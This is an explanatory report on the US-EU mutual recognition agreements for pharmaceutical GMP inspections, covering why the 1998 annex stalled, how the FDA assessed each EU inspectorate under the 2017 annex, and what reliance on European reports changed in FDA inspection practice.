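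Access to inspection reports was the harder problem. Americans can request Form 483s and warning letters under freedom of information law, and Public Citizen wanted a guarantee that they could still see the equivalent documents when a European authority did the inspection. The FDA said it would apply American disclosure law to whatever it received but could not make a foreign government release its records. A report that stayed in Europe would therefore be public only if European law required it.

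The Transatlantic Consumer Dialogue (TACD), a coalition that included Public Citizen, objected to equivalence itself. TACD (2001) argued that because GMP rules are safety standards, accepting European inspections meant indirectly accepting European standards for drugs sold in the United States. The FDA's position was that imported drugs still had to meet American requirements. However, according to the European Commission's *Mutual Recognition Agreements (MRAs) and Key Elements* (2004), inspectors would have applied their own side's GMP rules, so the FDA would have had to judge compliance with American rules from a report written to European ones. This can work if the report is detailed enough, but the two sides had not settled on one definition of GMP. The negotiators had put two definitions in the text and planned to merge them later, but in 1999 the parties agreed to assign one to each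 side instead.

### Why the work stopped

The transition period ended on 30 November 2001. Almost three years later, the European Commission reported "little activity" since the deadline and no decision to extend it. The Commission had asked the FDA several times for a programme for evaluating the member states, most recently in March 2003, and the FDA still seemed to be considering the matter. One part of the annex, a two-way alert system for dangerous products, did work. The Commission's account is the best contemporary evidence of the breakdown, but it gives the view of the party that was waiting for the FDA to act.

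Lack of resources is the explanation the FDA had predicted. Holston warned Congress in 1998 that the work might go more slowly than Europe and the industry expected, and the FDA had committed itself only as far as its resources allowed. That explains a delay well, but it is a weaker explanation for the lack of an evaluation programme more than four years after the agreement took effect, since writing one takes far fewer resources than carrying it out. Canada's agreement with the Community, which covered the same 15 member states, did become operational in February 2003, although its transition took more than four years instead of the planned 18 months.

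Doubts about its legal authority might have made the FDA cautious. TACD questioned whether the laws the FDA cited covered what it was doing, and whether it could enter into binding agreements of this kind. But Congress had told the FDA to support mutual recognition with the EU, and the FDA needed no new powers to explain how it would evaluate an inspectorate.

Pharmaceutical Technology's *EU–US Mutual Recognition Agreement on GMP Inspections* (2017) lists confidentiality as one of the main issues. In 2017 the FDA was still removing trade secrets from the reports it sent to Europe, while most EU countries could send it complete ones. A European inspectorate can't rely on a report with the manufacturing details blacked out. This was an obstacle to running the agreement, but it would not have prevented the FDA from assessing European inspectorates.

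The EU's 2004 enlargement cannot have been the original cause, because the transition period had expired more than two years earlier. The same article says that the competence of all the EU's inspectorates became critical after ten countries, most formerly communist, joined that year, and this may have made the agreement harder to revive. Even that effect is easy to overstate, because when the FDA assessed all the inspectorates under the later agreement, it recognised Hungary, Czechia and Lithuania about a year before Germany and the Netherlands (EMA, 2026).

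*End of TTIP?*, a trade news article from the winter of 2016–17, gives a different account. It says that after several joint inspections, the FDA proposed limiting the agreement to some member states and the EU refused. The article gives no source for this. The annex allowed a partial list, so a refusal would have been a political choice, consistent with the EU's later insistence on including every member. But if the FDA had never produced a programme for evaluating member states, as the Commission complained, it is hard to see how the FDA could have chosen between them.

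The best-documented problem is that the negotiators set a three-year deadline before anyone had a method for applying the criteria. They probably did not base the deadline on an estimate of the work, since the FDA could not give the GAO an up-to-date estimate even after the three years had begun. In August 1999 the FDA did not know how it would apply the criteria, and in 2003 the Commission was still asking how it would do so. The shortage of money made this worse, because staff had to develop the method alongside their normal duties. Without an agreed method, nobody could tell how far the work had got or how much more time it needed.

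### What a later agreement could fix

The 2017 agreement supplied the method that the 1998 agreement lacked, a "capability assessment" of each inspectorate by the FDA, and set staged deadlines. According to the FDA, its experts had observed EU officials auditing the member states' inspectorates since 2014, so they did not have to organise every assessment from scratch.

Negotiators could not solve the confidentiality problem by themselves, because it depended on American law. Congress changed that law in 2012, and the EMA argued that the FDA could now share trade secrets with other regulators. The EU had also grown, so by 2017 the FDA had 28 countries to assess instead of 15, and the EU still wanted all of them included. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, the new deal would end if the FDA had not assessed every country by July 2019.

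## The 2017 US–EU agreement on drug inspections

The United States signed a new annex on drug inspections on 19 January 2017, the last full day of the Obama administration, and the EU signed on 1 March. The annex replaced the one from 1998, and its full text is in *Decision No 1/2017 of 1 March 2017 of the Joint Committee* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017). The first four member states had to submit their evidence by 1 January, before either side had signed. Unlike in 1998, the two sides had worked on an assessment method for more than two years before signing.

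### What had changed since 1998

In July 2012 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to recognise foreign inspections. Under the U.S. Code's *Recognition of foreign government inspections*, the agency may make recognition agreements only with foreign governments or authorities that it has found capable of conducting inspections that meet American requirements. It must first carry out whatever reviews and audits it considers necessary to decide this. It can then use the results of a foreign inspection as evidence that a factory follows GMP. The law largely settled consumer groups' doubts about the FDA's authority to make these agreements. It also supplied the word "capability", which the FDA uses for its assessments. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) contrasts these agreements with confidentiality commitments, which let the FDA and a foreign regulator exchange inspection information without requiring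 either to recognise the other's inspections.

The EU had an audit system that the FDA could use. Since 2002 European inspectorates have audited one another under the Joint Audit Programme, partly to satisfy the countries that have mutual recognition agreements with the EU. According to HMA, the network of heads of Europe's medicines agencies, the programme covers 44 inspectorates for human and veterinary medicines. Each inspectorate first assesses itself against the PIC/S checklist, which has an EU addendum. Auditors from other inspectorates then visit, check the indicators on that list and agree a report with the audited authority, which proposes corrections. A group of officials from eight countries follows up the corrections and can take critical problems to the heads of agencies.

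The FDA and the EMA began comparing their inspection methods in May 2014, and that September the EU invited the FDA to observe its audits. According to RAPS (2017), a society for regulatory professionals, the FDA first watched British and Norwegian auditors assess Sweden's inspectorate, and by March 2017 it had observed 13 more audits. Each audit included a factory visit, where FDA staff could watch the auditors observe the local inspectors. The FDA learned how good the inspectors were and how strict the auditors were. It needed to know both because it planned to use the auditors' reports as evidence. Building on existing audits should also have saved the FDA much of the work it had expected in 1999.

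The remaining obstacle was that the FDA blacked out trade secrets in the reports it sent abroad. Dara Corrigan, an FDA associate commissioner, told a 2016 conference that her agency had compared redacted reports with complete ones. The FDA concluded that a foreign regulator could not identify trends from the redacted versions, according to ISPE (2016), a society of pharmaceutical engineers.

A second provision of the 2012 law, in Title 21 of the U.S. Code, allows the FDA to share trade secrets with a foreign government. The FDA commissioner must personally certify that the government has the authority and "demonstrated ability" to protect them. The government must promise in writing to keep the information secret unless the company agrees to its release or the United States declares a relevant public health emergency. The foreign government may use inspection information only for civil regulatory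 purposes, not for criminal prosecution.

The EMA and the European Commission's health directorate gave such a promise in August 2017, ten weeks before the agreement began to operate. EMA's *Confidentiality arrangements* describes it as allowing the FDA to share full inspection reports with EU regulators, and the National Academies call it a "super confidentiality commitment". However, the two bodies could pass trade secrets only to national regulators that had made their own arrangement with the FDA. *EMA and FDA to Begin Sharing Commercially Confidential Information* (Brennan, 2017) explains that the FDA therefore had to sign a similar commitment with each EU country. FDA's *Malta Medicines Authority* is an example of such a commitment. By July 2023 the FDA had agreements with all the EU regulators of human drugs.

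The European commitment, which the FDA publishes, creates no legal obligations. If someone requests an American report under the EU's law on access to documents, the European bodies will rely "in good faith" on the exceptions in that law, as the EU's Court of Justice interprets them. A court could still order them to release the report. They have also agreed to tell the FDA promptly if a court or parliamentary inquiry tries to obtain an American report, unless doing so would harm the investigation.

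The 2012 law helped regulators get fuller reports from each other, but it also made it harder for the American public to see foreign reports. Congress exempted the FDA from having to release inspection information that a foreign agency provides voluntarily, on condition of secrecy and under a written agreement. Public Citizen had wanted the law to guarantee public access. If the agreement sets no end date, the exemption lasts no more than 36 months. Congress and the courts can still obtain the information.

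### What each European authority had to prove

When a country joins the EU, EU law treats its inspectorate as equivalent to all the others from the first day. According to the European Commission's *EU/EEA Programme for Maintenance of Equivalence in Supervision of Good Manufacturing Practice* (2024), this status rests on the Commission's assessment of the country before it joins. The FDA decided that it could not rely on EU membership and had to examine the inspectorates of all 28 member states separately because, in its view, EU law leaves countries some discretion in how they carry it out.

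The 2017 annex has seven criteria, where the 1998 annex had 27. It doesn't match them to particular documents, but the main links are fairly clear:

| Criterion | Most relevant evidence |
|---|---|
| Legal authority to inspect factories against a GMP standard | Audit report and the documents behind it |
| Ethical management of conflicts of interest | Conflict-of-interest questionnaire |
| Ability to evaluate and reduce risks | Audit report |
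| Appropriate oversight of factories in its territory | Inventory of factories; audit report |
| Sufficient resources, which the authority uses | Audit report; inventory of factories |
| Trained inspectors who can identify practices that may harm patients | Observed inspection; inspection reports; training files |
| Tools to protect the public from poor-quality medicines | Audit report |

These criteria are no more precise than the ones Public Citizen criticised. The annex does not define "sufficient" resources or "appropriate" oversight, and it sets no pass mark. But the evidence improved, because each authority had to submit specified documents before the FDA would start its assessment. Each authority therefore knew in advance what to provide, and the FDA had comparable material on every country.

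The package began with the final report of a Joint Audit Programme audit that the FDA had been given the chance to observe, with three months' notice. The authority had to include the full report of the factory inspection that the auditors watched, along with any corrections. It also had to supply the documents that the auditors cited for indicators that the FDA considered essential or that had required corrective action. The FDA could therefore check the evidence behind a favourable audit on the points it cared about most, and see how the authority had dealt with its failings.

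One of the authority's leaders had to sign the conflict-of-interest questionnaire. The authority then supplied four inspection reports, including the one from the observed inspection, and its procedures for completing such reports. It also had to send its procedures for training inspectors and the training files of everyone who had carried out those four inspections, which let an assessor compare an inspector's preparation with the report that the inspector wrote. Finally, the authority listed the factories in its territory and the kinds of product they made. Overseeing many sterile plants requires different skills from overseeing a few tablet makers.

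The annex did not require reports to be chosen at random, but the FDA could ask for more, or waive an item and request something else. According to Redica Systems' *Update on US/EU MRA* (2021), which covers a talk by the FDA's Susan Laska, the assessment teams combined field inspectors with subject specialists from several parts of the agency.

The FDA then had 70 calendar days to decide, starting when it had an English translation of the complete package. The annex required the FDA only to send the documents for translation "within a reasonable timeframe". The FDA committed two teams, so it could assess two authorities at once. At 70 days per assessment, all 28 would have taken 980 days, but the final deadline was only 925 days after the first packages were due. The FDA therefore had to average somewhat less than 70 days per assessment.

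If the FDA rejected an authority, it had to explain why in enough detail for the authority to know what to correct. The Joint Sectoral Committee would try to discuss the steps and timing of a reassessment within three months. The reassessment would cover only the reasons for the rejection.

The FDA also uses reports of some inspections completed before it formally recognized an authority. This makes sense because an inspectorate is already competent before another regulator recognizes it. For each authority, the FDA calculates an earlier "reference date" and uses reports of inspections completed on or after that date. FDA's *U.S.-EU Mutual Recognition Agreement Frequently Asked Questions and Answers* (2023) lists what the agency considers when calculating the date, including the authority's latest PIC/S reassessment, its conflict-of-interest rules and when it completed its corrections.

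### How the EU assessed the FDA

The EU instead audited the FDA along the lines of the Joint Audit Programme, taking PIC/S audits into account, and separately compared American GMP requirements with its own. For the audit, European officials visited three of the FDA's district offices, its main campus and a drug laboratory in 2015. The annex gave the EU until 1 July 2017 to finish, and the EU confirmed the FDA's equivalence that June.

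The two sides also used different legal tests. The EU assessed "equivalence", which the annex defines much as the 1998 text did. The FDA assessed "capability", because the 2012 law requires it to find that a foreign authority can conduct inspections that meet American requirements. Neither test requires identical procedures. Since both sides drew on much the same audit method, the tests probably differed less in practice than in definition, though the EU compared laws more fully while the FDA concentrated on how each authority worked.

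### Five deadlines

The annex divided the FDA's work into five stages. The dates in EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement (MRA)* (2026) show that the FDA met every deadline and was never ahead of the required total.

| Deadline | Assessments due | Authorities recognised in this stage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 November 2017 | 8 | Austria, Croatia, France, Italy, Malta, Spain, Sweden, United Kingdom | 8 |
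| 1 March 2018 | 4 | Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Romania | 12 |
| 1 June 2018 | 2 | Ireland, Lithuania | 14 |
| 1 December 2018 | 6 | Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Finland, Latvia, Estonia | 20 |
| 15 July 2019 | 8 | Poland, Slovenia, Bulgaria, Cyprus, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Germany, Slovakia | 28 |

The United Kingdom is missing from current lists because it left the EU, but *MRA*, a trade news item from the time, includes it among the first eight. The FDA's *European Union (EU) Mutual Recognition Agreement* dates Estonia's recognition to November 2019. This must be a mistake, because Abram and Abdoo announced in July 2019, in *FDA Statement on Ensuring Patient Safety, Manufacturing Quality through EU Partnership*, that the FDA had found all 28 authorities capable.

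Missing the first deadline would have delayed the articles on accepting reports, requesting inspections and monitoring authorities. These were to apply from 1 November 2017, or once the FDA had completed at least eight assessments, if that was later. Missing the final deadline would have ended the annex, even for countries that the FDA had already recognised. The FDA was responsible only for packages that arrived complete and on time. Each late package would have extended the final deadline by 90 days, so a slow member state could not have ended the annex by itself.

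The recognition dates suggest that the deadlines determined how quickly the FDA worked. It recognised the first three groups on the day each was due, and four of the last eight authorities in the final five weeks. The order of recognition is a poor guide to how good the inspectorates were. Germany was among the first eight countries whose audits the FDA observed, but the second-last to be recognised. Part of the reason may be that German inspectors work for the federal states. Under the annex, one coordinating office represented all the state authorities. Abram and Abdoo say that differences in how member states organise and govern their inspectorates were a complication.

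Until the FDA recognised a country's authority, the annex allowed a recognised authority from another country to inspect factories there instead. For example, if the FDA wanted a routine inspection of a German factory in 2018, it had to notify the German authority and the EMA. They had 30 days to tell the FDA whether a recognised authority, such as France's, would inspect the factory by the date the FDA wanted. The German authority and the FDA could each join that inspection. If no recognised authority would do it, the FDA could inspect the factory itself, and the German authority could join.

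### Pressure to recognise everyone

The FDA only had to finish assessing each authority by July 2019, so a rejection would have met the deadline. But a rejection could have been almost as damaging as a missed deadline. If the EU disagreed with an assessment and the Joint Sectoral Committee could not resolve the dispute, the EU could end the annex with three months' formal notice. European importers also could not stop retesting batches of American medicines until the FDA had recognised all the member states, so one unrecognised inspectorate would have prolonged retesting for all American exporters.

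Under that kind of pressure, an assessor might pass an authority that it should have failed. The FDA also had the option of partial recognition, because the annex allows the list of recognised authorities to include limits on products or types of inspection. It used this option for Malta and Slovakia.

The FDA recognised Malta in the first group, so it can rely on a Maltese inspection report about an ordinary tablet factory. The recognition does not cover inspections of sterile medicines, biological products or highly potent non-sterile drugs, which are some of the hardest products to make safely. A sterile injection can infect a patient if bacteria get into it during filling, and traces of a highly potent drug can contaminate other products made in the same building.

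Slovakia's recognition is much narrower. It covers only single-product factories that make chemically synthesised active ingredients for medicines taken by mouth. It does not cover a Slovak report on a factory that turns such an ingredient into tablets. The FDA announced this recognition on 11 July 2019, four days before the annex would have ended.

The deadline seems to have influenced the Slovak decision. With a few more months, the FDA might have waited until it could recognise more of the inspectorate's work. But the limits are specific, which suggests that the assessors looked closely at what Slovak inspectors could do and refused to recognise more than that. The annex requires the two sides to publish the list of recognised authorities but not the assessments behind it, so outsiders can't check whether the FDA gave any of the other 26 authorities the benefit of the doubt.

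### What it means to accept a report

Each side must accept official GMP documents from the other's recognised authorities about factories in those authorities' territory. These documents include inspection reports, European certificates and statements of non-compliance, and the FDA's Form 483s, warning letters and import alerts. Under the annex, accepting a document only means relying on "the factual findings" in it. In 1998 the importing side had promised to "normally endorse" the reports it received, which sounds closer to agreeing with them.

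If a European inspector writes that a cold store was at 11 °C for six hours, that this was a minor deficiency and that the factory complies with GMP, the FDA relies on the temperature and the duration. It can decide for itself that the deficiency was serious and the site is unacceptable. If a European authority issues a statement of non-compliance, the FDA has to consider the facts behind it but doesn't have to ban the factory's products. The FDA needs full inspection reports because a certificate contains few facts, which is why the trade secrets in those reports caused so much trouble.

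The FDA's reviewers in Maryland can regrade a deficiency, but they can't discover one that the inspector in Europe missed. BioPharm International reports that the FDA inspected about 400 drug sites in the EU in 2016 and gave 5% of them (around 20) its worst grade, "official action indicated". When the FDA relies on a European inspection instead of doing its own, it needs the inspectors to notice and record the problems at such sites, even if they would grade them less severely. The seven criteria therefore include inspectors' ability to identify dangerous practices, although the FDA draws its own conclusions.

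The duty to accept documents applies mainly to routine surveillance inspections of factories that already supply the market. A recognised authority can ask another to inspect a site before a drug's approval, but the second authority may decline. Each side may also accept, on its own terms, the other's reports on factories in third countries such as India. The annex excludes human blood, plasma, tissues and organs, as well as veterinary vaccines and similar products. It left human vaccines, plasma-derived medicines and other veterinary medicines for later decisions.

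### A French report with a missing investigation

A hypothetical factory near Lyon fills sterile vials for the American market, and the FDA's risk model ranks it high for a routine inspection. France's medicines agency, the ANSM, inspected the site a few months ago. The FDA has recognised the ANSM without limits on products since November 2017, so it asks for the report instead of sending a team. The ANSM has 30 calendar days to provide it. The trade article *EU GMP Non-Compliance Report might lead to FDA Import Stop in future* warned companies expecting fewer inspectors that, if there were no recent inspection, the FDA could ask for one or carry out its own.

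The American reviewer starts with the scope of the inspection. Laska says FDA reviewers ask whether it covered the products shipped to the United States and how any deficiencies could affect them. They ask the same about reports from the FDA's own inspectors. In this case, the French inspectors examined the right filling line. According to the report's summary, three batches had failed sterility tests since the previous inspection and the company had investigated all three properly, but the detailed section describes only two investigations.

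The reviewer can rely on the finding that three batches failed. "Properly" is the inspectors' conclusion, and the FDA is free to disagree with it. The reviewer can't tell whether the inspectors examined the missing investigation and left it out of the report, or never saw it.

The annex lets a side refuse a document in specific circumstances, such as "material inconsistencies or inadequacies in an inspection report". A missing investigation into vials that may have contained bacteria would probably qualify, but a wrong postcode would not. If the FDA refuses the report, it must give its reasons to the EU and the ANSM, and it may ask for clarification. The annex sets no fixed deadline for the ANSM's reply, but the ANSM must try to respond in good time, normally with input from someone who was on the inspection. The agreement also allows FDA experts to talk directly to a partner's inspectors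 about a factory, so the reviewer would probably ask about the missing investigation before formally refusing the report.

The French inspector might reply that the third investigation was still open during the visit, and send the company's final report, which traces the failure to a torn glove. The FDA can then accept the inspection report and grade the site. It may still judge the site more harshly than the ANSM does, for instance if it sees three failures on one line as a pattern.

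The inspector might instead admit that nobody looked at the third investigation. If the FDA decides that the site needs a new inspection, it should first ask the ANSM to do it, stating the reason, the exact issues to examine and when it needs the results. The ANSM has 15 calendar days to acknowledge the request and confirm whether it will meet that deadline. If the ANSM declines, the FDA can do the inspection itself, and the ANSM has the right to join.

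These steps could take months, but the FDA doesn't have to go through all of them when it thinks patients are in danger. Under the safeguard clause, it can inspect any factory in the EU after notifying the other side in writing, although the annex says this "should be an exception". It can also take whatever other action it considers necessary to protect health.

If the FDA does visit and finds problems that the French report did not mention, that alone would not prove the ANSM's inspectors are incompetent. The FDA describes an inspection as a snapshot, in which inspectors record only what they see at the time. The factory may have changed since the French visit, or the two teams may have looked at different rooms. The regulators are supposed to discuss why their results differ. For the third investigation, though, the ANSM would have to explain why its report approved something its inspectors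 had not checked.

### How an authority keeps or loses recognition

If the FDA kept finding gaps like this in French reports, it could suspend its recognition of the ANSM without the EU's agreement. Under PIC/S, by contrast, any member could at that time block another's expulsion. The FDA would have to give objective reasons in writing and, if asked, discuss in the Joint Sectoral Committee what the ANSM needed to correct. The suspension would last until the FDA and the EU agreed to lift it or the ANSM passed a reassessment. The FDA would still accept reports that the ANSM had issued before the suspension, unless it saw a risk to health. This would spare it from repeating years of inspections, but if French inspectors had been careless for some time, the older reports might be unreliable too.

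To find such problems earlier, each side must monitor its own recognised authorities through regular audits. The FDA requires every recognised member state authority to be audited every five to six years, and may observe these audits. If six years pass without one, the FDA can audit the authority itself, and the EU has the equivalent right. The text in the Official Journal of the European Union allows each side to invite the other to take part in its monitoring, at the visitor's expense, and requires each to report significant changes to its audit programme.

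The European Commission has since added requirements for what inspectorates do between audits. Each is expected to attend at least 90% of the meetings of the EU inspectors' working group over five years and to provide auditors for the Joint Audit Programme at least every two years. Each inspectorate also keeps a "maintenance dossier" with its audit reports, evidence of training and joint inspections, and proof that it has enough capacity to inspect factories as often as it should. Partners such as the FDA can ask for this evidence, but the inspectorate must agree before anyone shares confidential parts of it.

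Auditing 44 inspectorates every five to six years takes between seven and nine audits a year. According to HMA, the programme carried out only three in 2022 and eleven in 2023, with fifteen planned for 2024 and nine for 2025. If those plans held, the average over the four years was between nine and ten, enough to restore the cycle. Some inspectorates could still be overdue, so the FDA would have to check the date of each authority's last audit.

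## What reliance on drug inspections has changed in practice

The US–EU agreement began to operate in November 2017, and by 2023 it was saving the FDA almost 200 inspections a year. It is harder to tell whether the FDA used the time to inspect riskier factories, and there is very little evidence on whether medicines became safer.

### Inspections the FDA did not repeat

According to early FDA figures in Abdoo's *Measuring the Impact of the Pharmaceutical Annex* (2019), the agency deferred 157 inspections in the EU over about two years after reviewing information from European inspectorates. European authorities did 29 inspections at the FDA's request, and the FDA did 14 at the EU's. The FDA may still decide to visit a factory after deferring its inspection.

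The GAO reported in 2024 that the FDA had used European reports in place of about 100 of its own routine inspections in fiscal year 2019, over 160 in 2020 and almost 200 in 2023. The number dipped between 2020 and 2023 because the pandemic left all regulators with fewer inspections to share. The FDA carried out 1,065 drug inspections itself in 2023, so European reports made up roughly one in six of the combined total, up from about one in eighteen in 2019.

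If each avoided inspection saves the FDA 20 person-days, as industry authors have assumed, 200 avoided inspections save 4,000 person-days, or about a year's work for 18 people. But FDA staff still have to read the European reports, ask about gaps and track the audits of each inspectorate. In 1999 the FDA expected the first year of operating the old agreement to take 20 staff-years, which would have cancelled out a saving of this size. The present agreement may well take less staff time to run, since European auditors do much of the checking. Knowing whether it produces a net saving would require a benefit–cost analysis, which the FDA told the National Academies it planned to do.

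The FDA still inspects some European factories itself. According to the GAO, it may do so because a European report covers the wrong part of a factory, because it has a tip from a confidential informant, or because it expects to end up in court. The FDA also regulates some products as drugs that European regulators treat as cosmetics, such as sunscreen and anti-cavity toothpaste, so there may be no European drug inspection to rely on. European authorities also don't carry out some of the inspections the FDA requests because they can't fit them in on time.

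The FDA also looks at reports from regulators it has not formally recognised, including other PIC/S members. It can't simply substitute these for its own inspections, and it has to judge each one individually. One report was three pages long and had too little detail to use. From 2021 to 2023 the FDA used foreign inspection information over 120 times when reviewing applications for new drugs or manufacturing changes, and fewer than 20 of those reports came from outside Europe. Formal recognition takes years to set up, but afterwards each report takes much less work to use.

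European inspections show less sign of change. EMA's *Questions & Answers on the impact of Mutual Recognition Agreement* (2026) states that member states will not duplicate FDA inspections. Yet EMA's figures for 2025 include 160 European GMP certificates for sites in the United States, more than for India (135) or China (49). The US figure was 118 in 2022 and has been between 155 and 165 since 2023. A note to an earlier version of the table, in EMA's *Inspections and compliance*, describes the certificates as outcomes of inspections. Some of these inspections probably concerned products outside the agreement or medicines awaiting approval, and one visit may lead to several certificates. The table therefore doesn't prove that European inspectors are repeating the FDA's work, but it also provides no evidence that they have shifted inspections from the United States to Asia.

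Drug companies report a similar difference. In EFPIA's survey of 2025 inspections, foreign inspections by the United States were decreasing, while those by European authorities were "stable at a high level". Foreign inspections declined overall, and for the first time in 23 years companies reported no new country starting them. EFPIA sees the decline as a good sign for reliance, but a shortage of inspectors at the FDA would also reduce its foreign inspections.

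### Where the freed inspectors went

The FDA had hoped that relying on European reports would let it move inspectors to riskier factories. The GAO's figures on inspections by country before and after the pandemic allow a rough check of whether this happened. They leave out inspections that the FDA replaced with a European report.

| Country | FDA inspections, fiscal 2019 | FDA inspections, fiscal 2023 | Change | Sites subject to inspection, January 2024 |
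|---|---|---|---|---|
| India | 305 | 212 | −30% | 592 |
| China | 167 | 90 | −46% | 487 |
| Germany | 69 | 20 | −71% | 195 |
| Switzerland | 29 | 37 | +28% | 77 |
| Canada | 70 | 33 | −53% | 130 |
| Japan | 51 | 32 | −37% | 124 |
| Other foreign countries | 286 | 197 | −31% | 1,158 |
| United States | 694 | 444 | −36% | 1,980 |
| Total | 1,671 | 1,065 | −36% | 4,743 |

The clearest sign that reliance affected where the FDA inspected comes from Germany. The FDA recognised Germany's inspectorates in June 2019, near the end of that fiscal year, and by 2023 its own inspections there had fallen twice as fast as its inspections overall. Inspections rose in Switzerland, whose agreement with the FDA dates only from 2023. But they also fell by more than half in Canada, which had no such agreement, so reliance may not explain all of the German decline.

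The FDA's inspections in India and China fell from 472 in 2019 to 302 in 2023, even though its inspectors were staying away from Germany. In 2023, China had about 18 inspections for every 100 sites, compared with 22 in the United States. FDA officials told the GAO that a larger proportion of foreign trips now go to India and China because there is less need to visit Europe. However, the two countries' combined share of foreign inspections barely changed, from just over 48% in 2019 to just under 49% in 2023. This comparison may miss some of the shift, because one trip can include several inspections and the FDA was already relying on some European authorities in 2019.

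Without the agreement, inspections in India and China might have fallen further, because the FDA had fewer experienced investigators in 2023 and would have had to send some of them to Europe. The agreement therefore probably helped the FDA limit the decline in inspections outside Europe, which is a smaller benefit than the agency had hoped for.

A factory's country is also only a rough guide to its risk, since India has good factories and Germany has bad ones. In fiscal year 2024, sites that the FDA considers relatively high-risk made up a larger share of its planned routine inspections for the first time since the pandemic began. The GAO connects this change with the shorter inspections of low-risk sites that the FDA introduced to deal with its pandemic backlog, rather than with European inspection reports.

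Another possible sign of better targeting is the share of inspections that end in the FDA's worst grade. It rose from 13% in 2019 to 30% in 2021, when the agency did few routine inspections and concentrated on sites with known problems. By 2023, after routine inspections had resumed, it was close to the 2019 level. If reliance had sent many inspectors to much worse factories, the share would probably have stayed higher. This is weak evidence, because the grade also depends on the inspectors' experience and the reason for the inspection.

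Staff losses offset much of whatever time the FDA saved by relying on other regulators' inspections. From October 2021 to June 2024, the agency hired 105 people into its main group of drug investigators and lost the same number. New investigators need two or three years of experience before they can inspect foreign factories alone, and in June 2024 over a third of the group lacked that experience. Seven of the nine investigator posts in the FDA's China office were vacant, as were four of the seven in India.

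Reliance may be adding to the loss of investigators. FDA officials named travel as the main reason investigators leave, and one described a trip to China with 41 hours in transit. When European reports replace visits to Germany or France, the trips that remain are the longer and harder ones. An agency that plans to send inspectors freed by reliance to more difficult places also has to persuade them to stay.

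### Inspecting abroad without warning

Even when FDA investigators reach a factory in India or China, they may see less than they would at home. The GAO reported in 2022 that the agency generally announced foreign inspections, up to 12 weeks in advance, but almost never warned domestic factories. That much notice gives a factory time to clean up. Investigators also depended on translators supplied by the company they were inspecting, so those who couldn't follow a conversation might not know what the translator left out.

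The pandemic then stopped most of the FDA's foreign inspections. The agency carried out three between March and 1 October 2020, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the previous two years. European reports were useful, but most covered factories in Europe, so they could not replace inspections in India.

In March 2022 the FDA began a trial of unannounced inspections in India and China. By May 2024 it had started 94 in India and 16 in China, according to the GAO. Travel restrictions, visa procedures and new Chinese laws on espionage and national security slowed the inspections in China. Unannounced inspections also take more staff, because the FDA sends two investigators for their safety where it usually sent one before. An FDA enforcement official said the agency carried out more unannounced inspections in fiscal year 2026 than the year before, according to RAPS's *FDA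 unannounced foreign inspections in China and India increased in FY 2026*.

Unannounced inspections are the kind of work that freed inspectors were supposed to do, and they may help patients more than extra visits with 12 weeks' notice would. But an increase in them doesn't show that European reports made it possible, because the staff time could also have come from other sources, such as new hiring and special funding for the trial.

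### More products and more countries

The agreement has also reduced laboratory testing. Since July 2019, the "qualified person" responsible for releasing an importer's batches has been able to skip retesting American medicines after verifying that they were made and tested in the United States. The manufacturer must send a signed certificate with each batch. Europe therefore gives up a second check on American medicines, though that check may not have been very powerful.

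Veterinary medicines took longer, although the FDA had already recognised the same countries' inspectorates for human medicines. In some countries, a different authority is responsible for veterinary medicines. According to the EMA, the EU recognised the FDA for veterinary medicines on 30 May 2023, and the FDA recognised 16 member states the same day. The FDA added nine more by September 2025 and completed its assessments on 29 May 2026, when import testing of American veterinary medicines also ended.

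The FDA and European regulators have been slower to rely on each other's inspections in third countries, although doing so could save trips to India and China. The FDA began to accept European inspections outside Europe in March 2020. According to the GAO, it used about 30 such reports in place of its own inspections in fiscal year 2021 but fewer than five in 2023, because European inspectors were travelling less, which left fewer recent inspections to rely on.

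The EU did not reciprocate for more than five years. Taylor (2025), in *Euro Roundup*, reports that European inspectorates were still piloting the idea in 2023. Since 1 October 2025, a European authority reviewing an application to sell a medicine may use an FDA inspection of a factory in, say, India to postpone the inspection it would normally carry out itself. The arrangement is voluntary, and the authority weighs the risk in each case. The EMA encourages companies to submit FDA inspection reports with their applications, so that a company can start the process without waiting for one regulator to ask the other.

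The National Academies had urged both sides in 2020 to do this immediately. Their committee saw no reason to trust an authority's inspections at home but doubt its inspections abroad. The GAO's findings on notice and translation are one reason for doubt, because a French inspector who does excellent work in France may still miss things in India if the factory has had weeks to prepare and provides the interpreter. But a second regulator would face the same obstacles, so it is probably better to improve foreign inspections and then share them.

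The agreement still does not apply to human vaccines or medicines made from blood plasma. In 2020 the National Academies expected both to be included by 2022, but as of June 2026 the two sides had not decided whether to include them. Advanced therapies, such as gene therapies, and medicines for clinical trials are also excluded for now.

### Sharing inspections of active-ingredient makers

A looser arrangement, the International Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient (API) Inspection Programme, already covers many of the factories in Asia. An API is the part of a medicine that produces its effect, and one API factory can supply many companies that make finished tablets. In 2008 contaminated heparin, a blood thinner made with ingredients from China, led regulators to coordinate their inspections of such factories. The FDA, Australia's regulator, the EMA and several European authorities started the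 programme as a pilot.

The participants compare lists of the factories they plan to inspect, exchange reports and sometimes visit a site together, but they don't recognise each other's inspections. EMA's *Programme to rationalise international GMP inspections of active pharmaceutical ingredients/active substances manufacturers* sets the entry conditions. An authority must have a working inspectorate with a routine inspection programme for active ingredients, apply the international GMP standard for those ingredients or an equivalent, and have confidentiality arrangements with the other members. These conditions are much less demanding than the FDA's assessment of each European inspectorate, which is reasonable because every participant remains free to ignore the information it receives.

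During the 24-month pilot, the participants found 97 sites that interested regulators in all three regions, exchanged nearly 100 reports and carried out nine joint inspections, according to EMA's *European Medicines Agency and its international partners complete successful inspection pilots*. The WHO joined as an observer in 2012, followed by Canada in 2015 and Japan in 2016. The EMA reports that all three became full members in 2016.

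From 2011 to 2016, participants carried out 1,333 inspections at 458 sites of common interest, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *API Manufacturing Inspections*. India had 49% of the sites and China 36%. Each site had an average of about three inspections in six years. The average doesn't show whether participants sensibly spread out their visits and read each other's reports, or wastefully sent three teams in the same year and none for the next five. *Regulators' Teamwork on Inspecting API Manufacturers Supports Better GMP Oversight, Report Finds* (Brennan, 2018) notes that the number of sites inspected rose, which is at least consistent with better use of inspectors.

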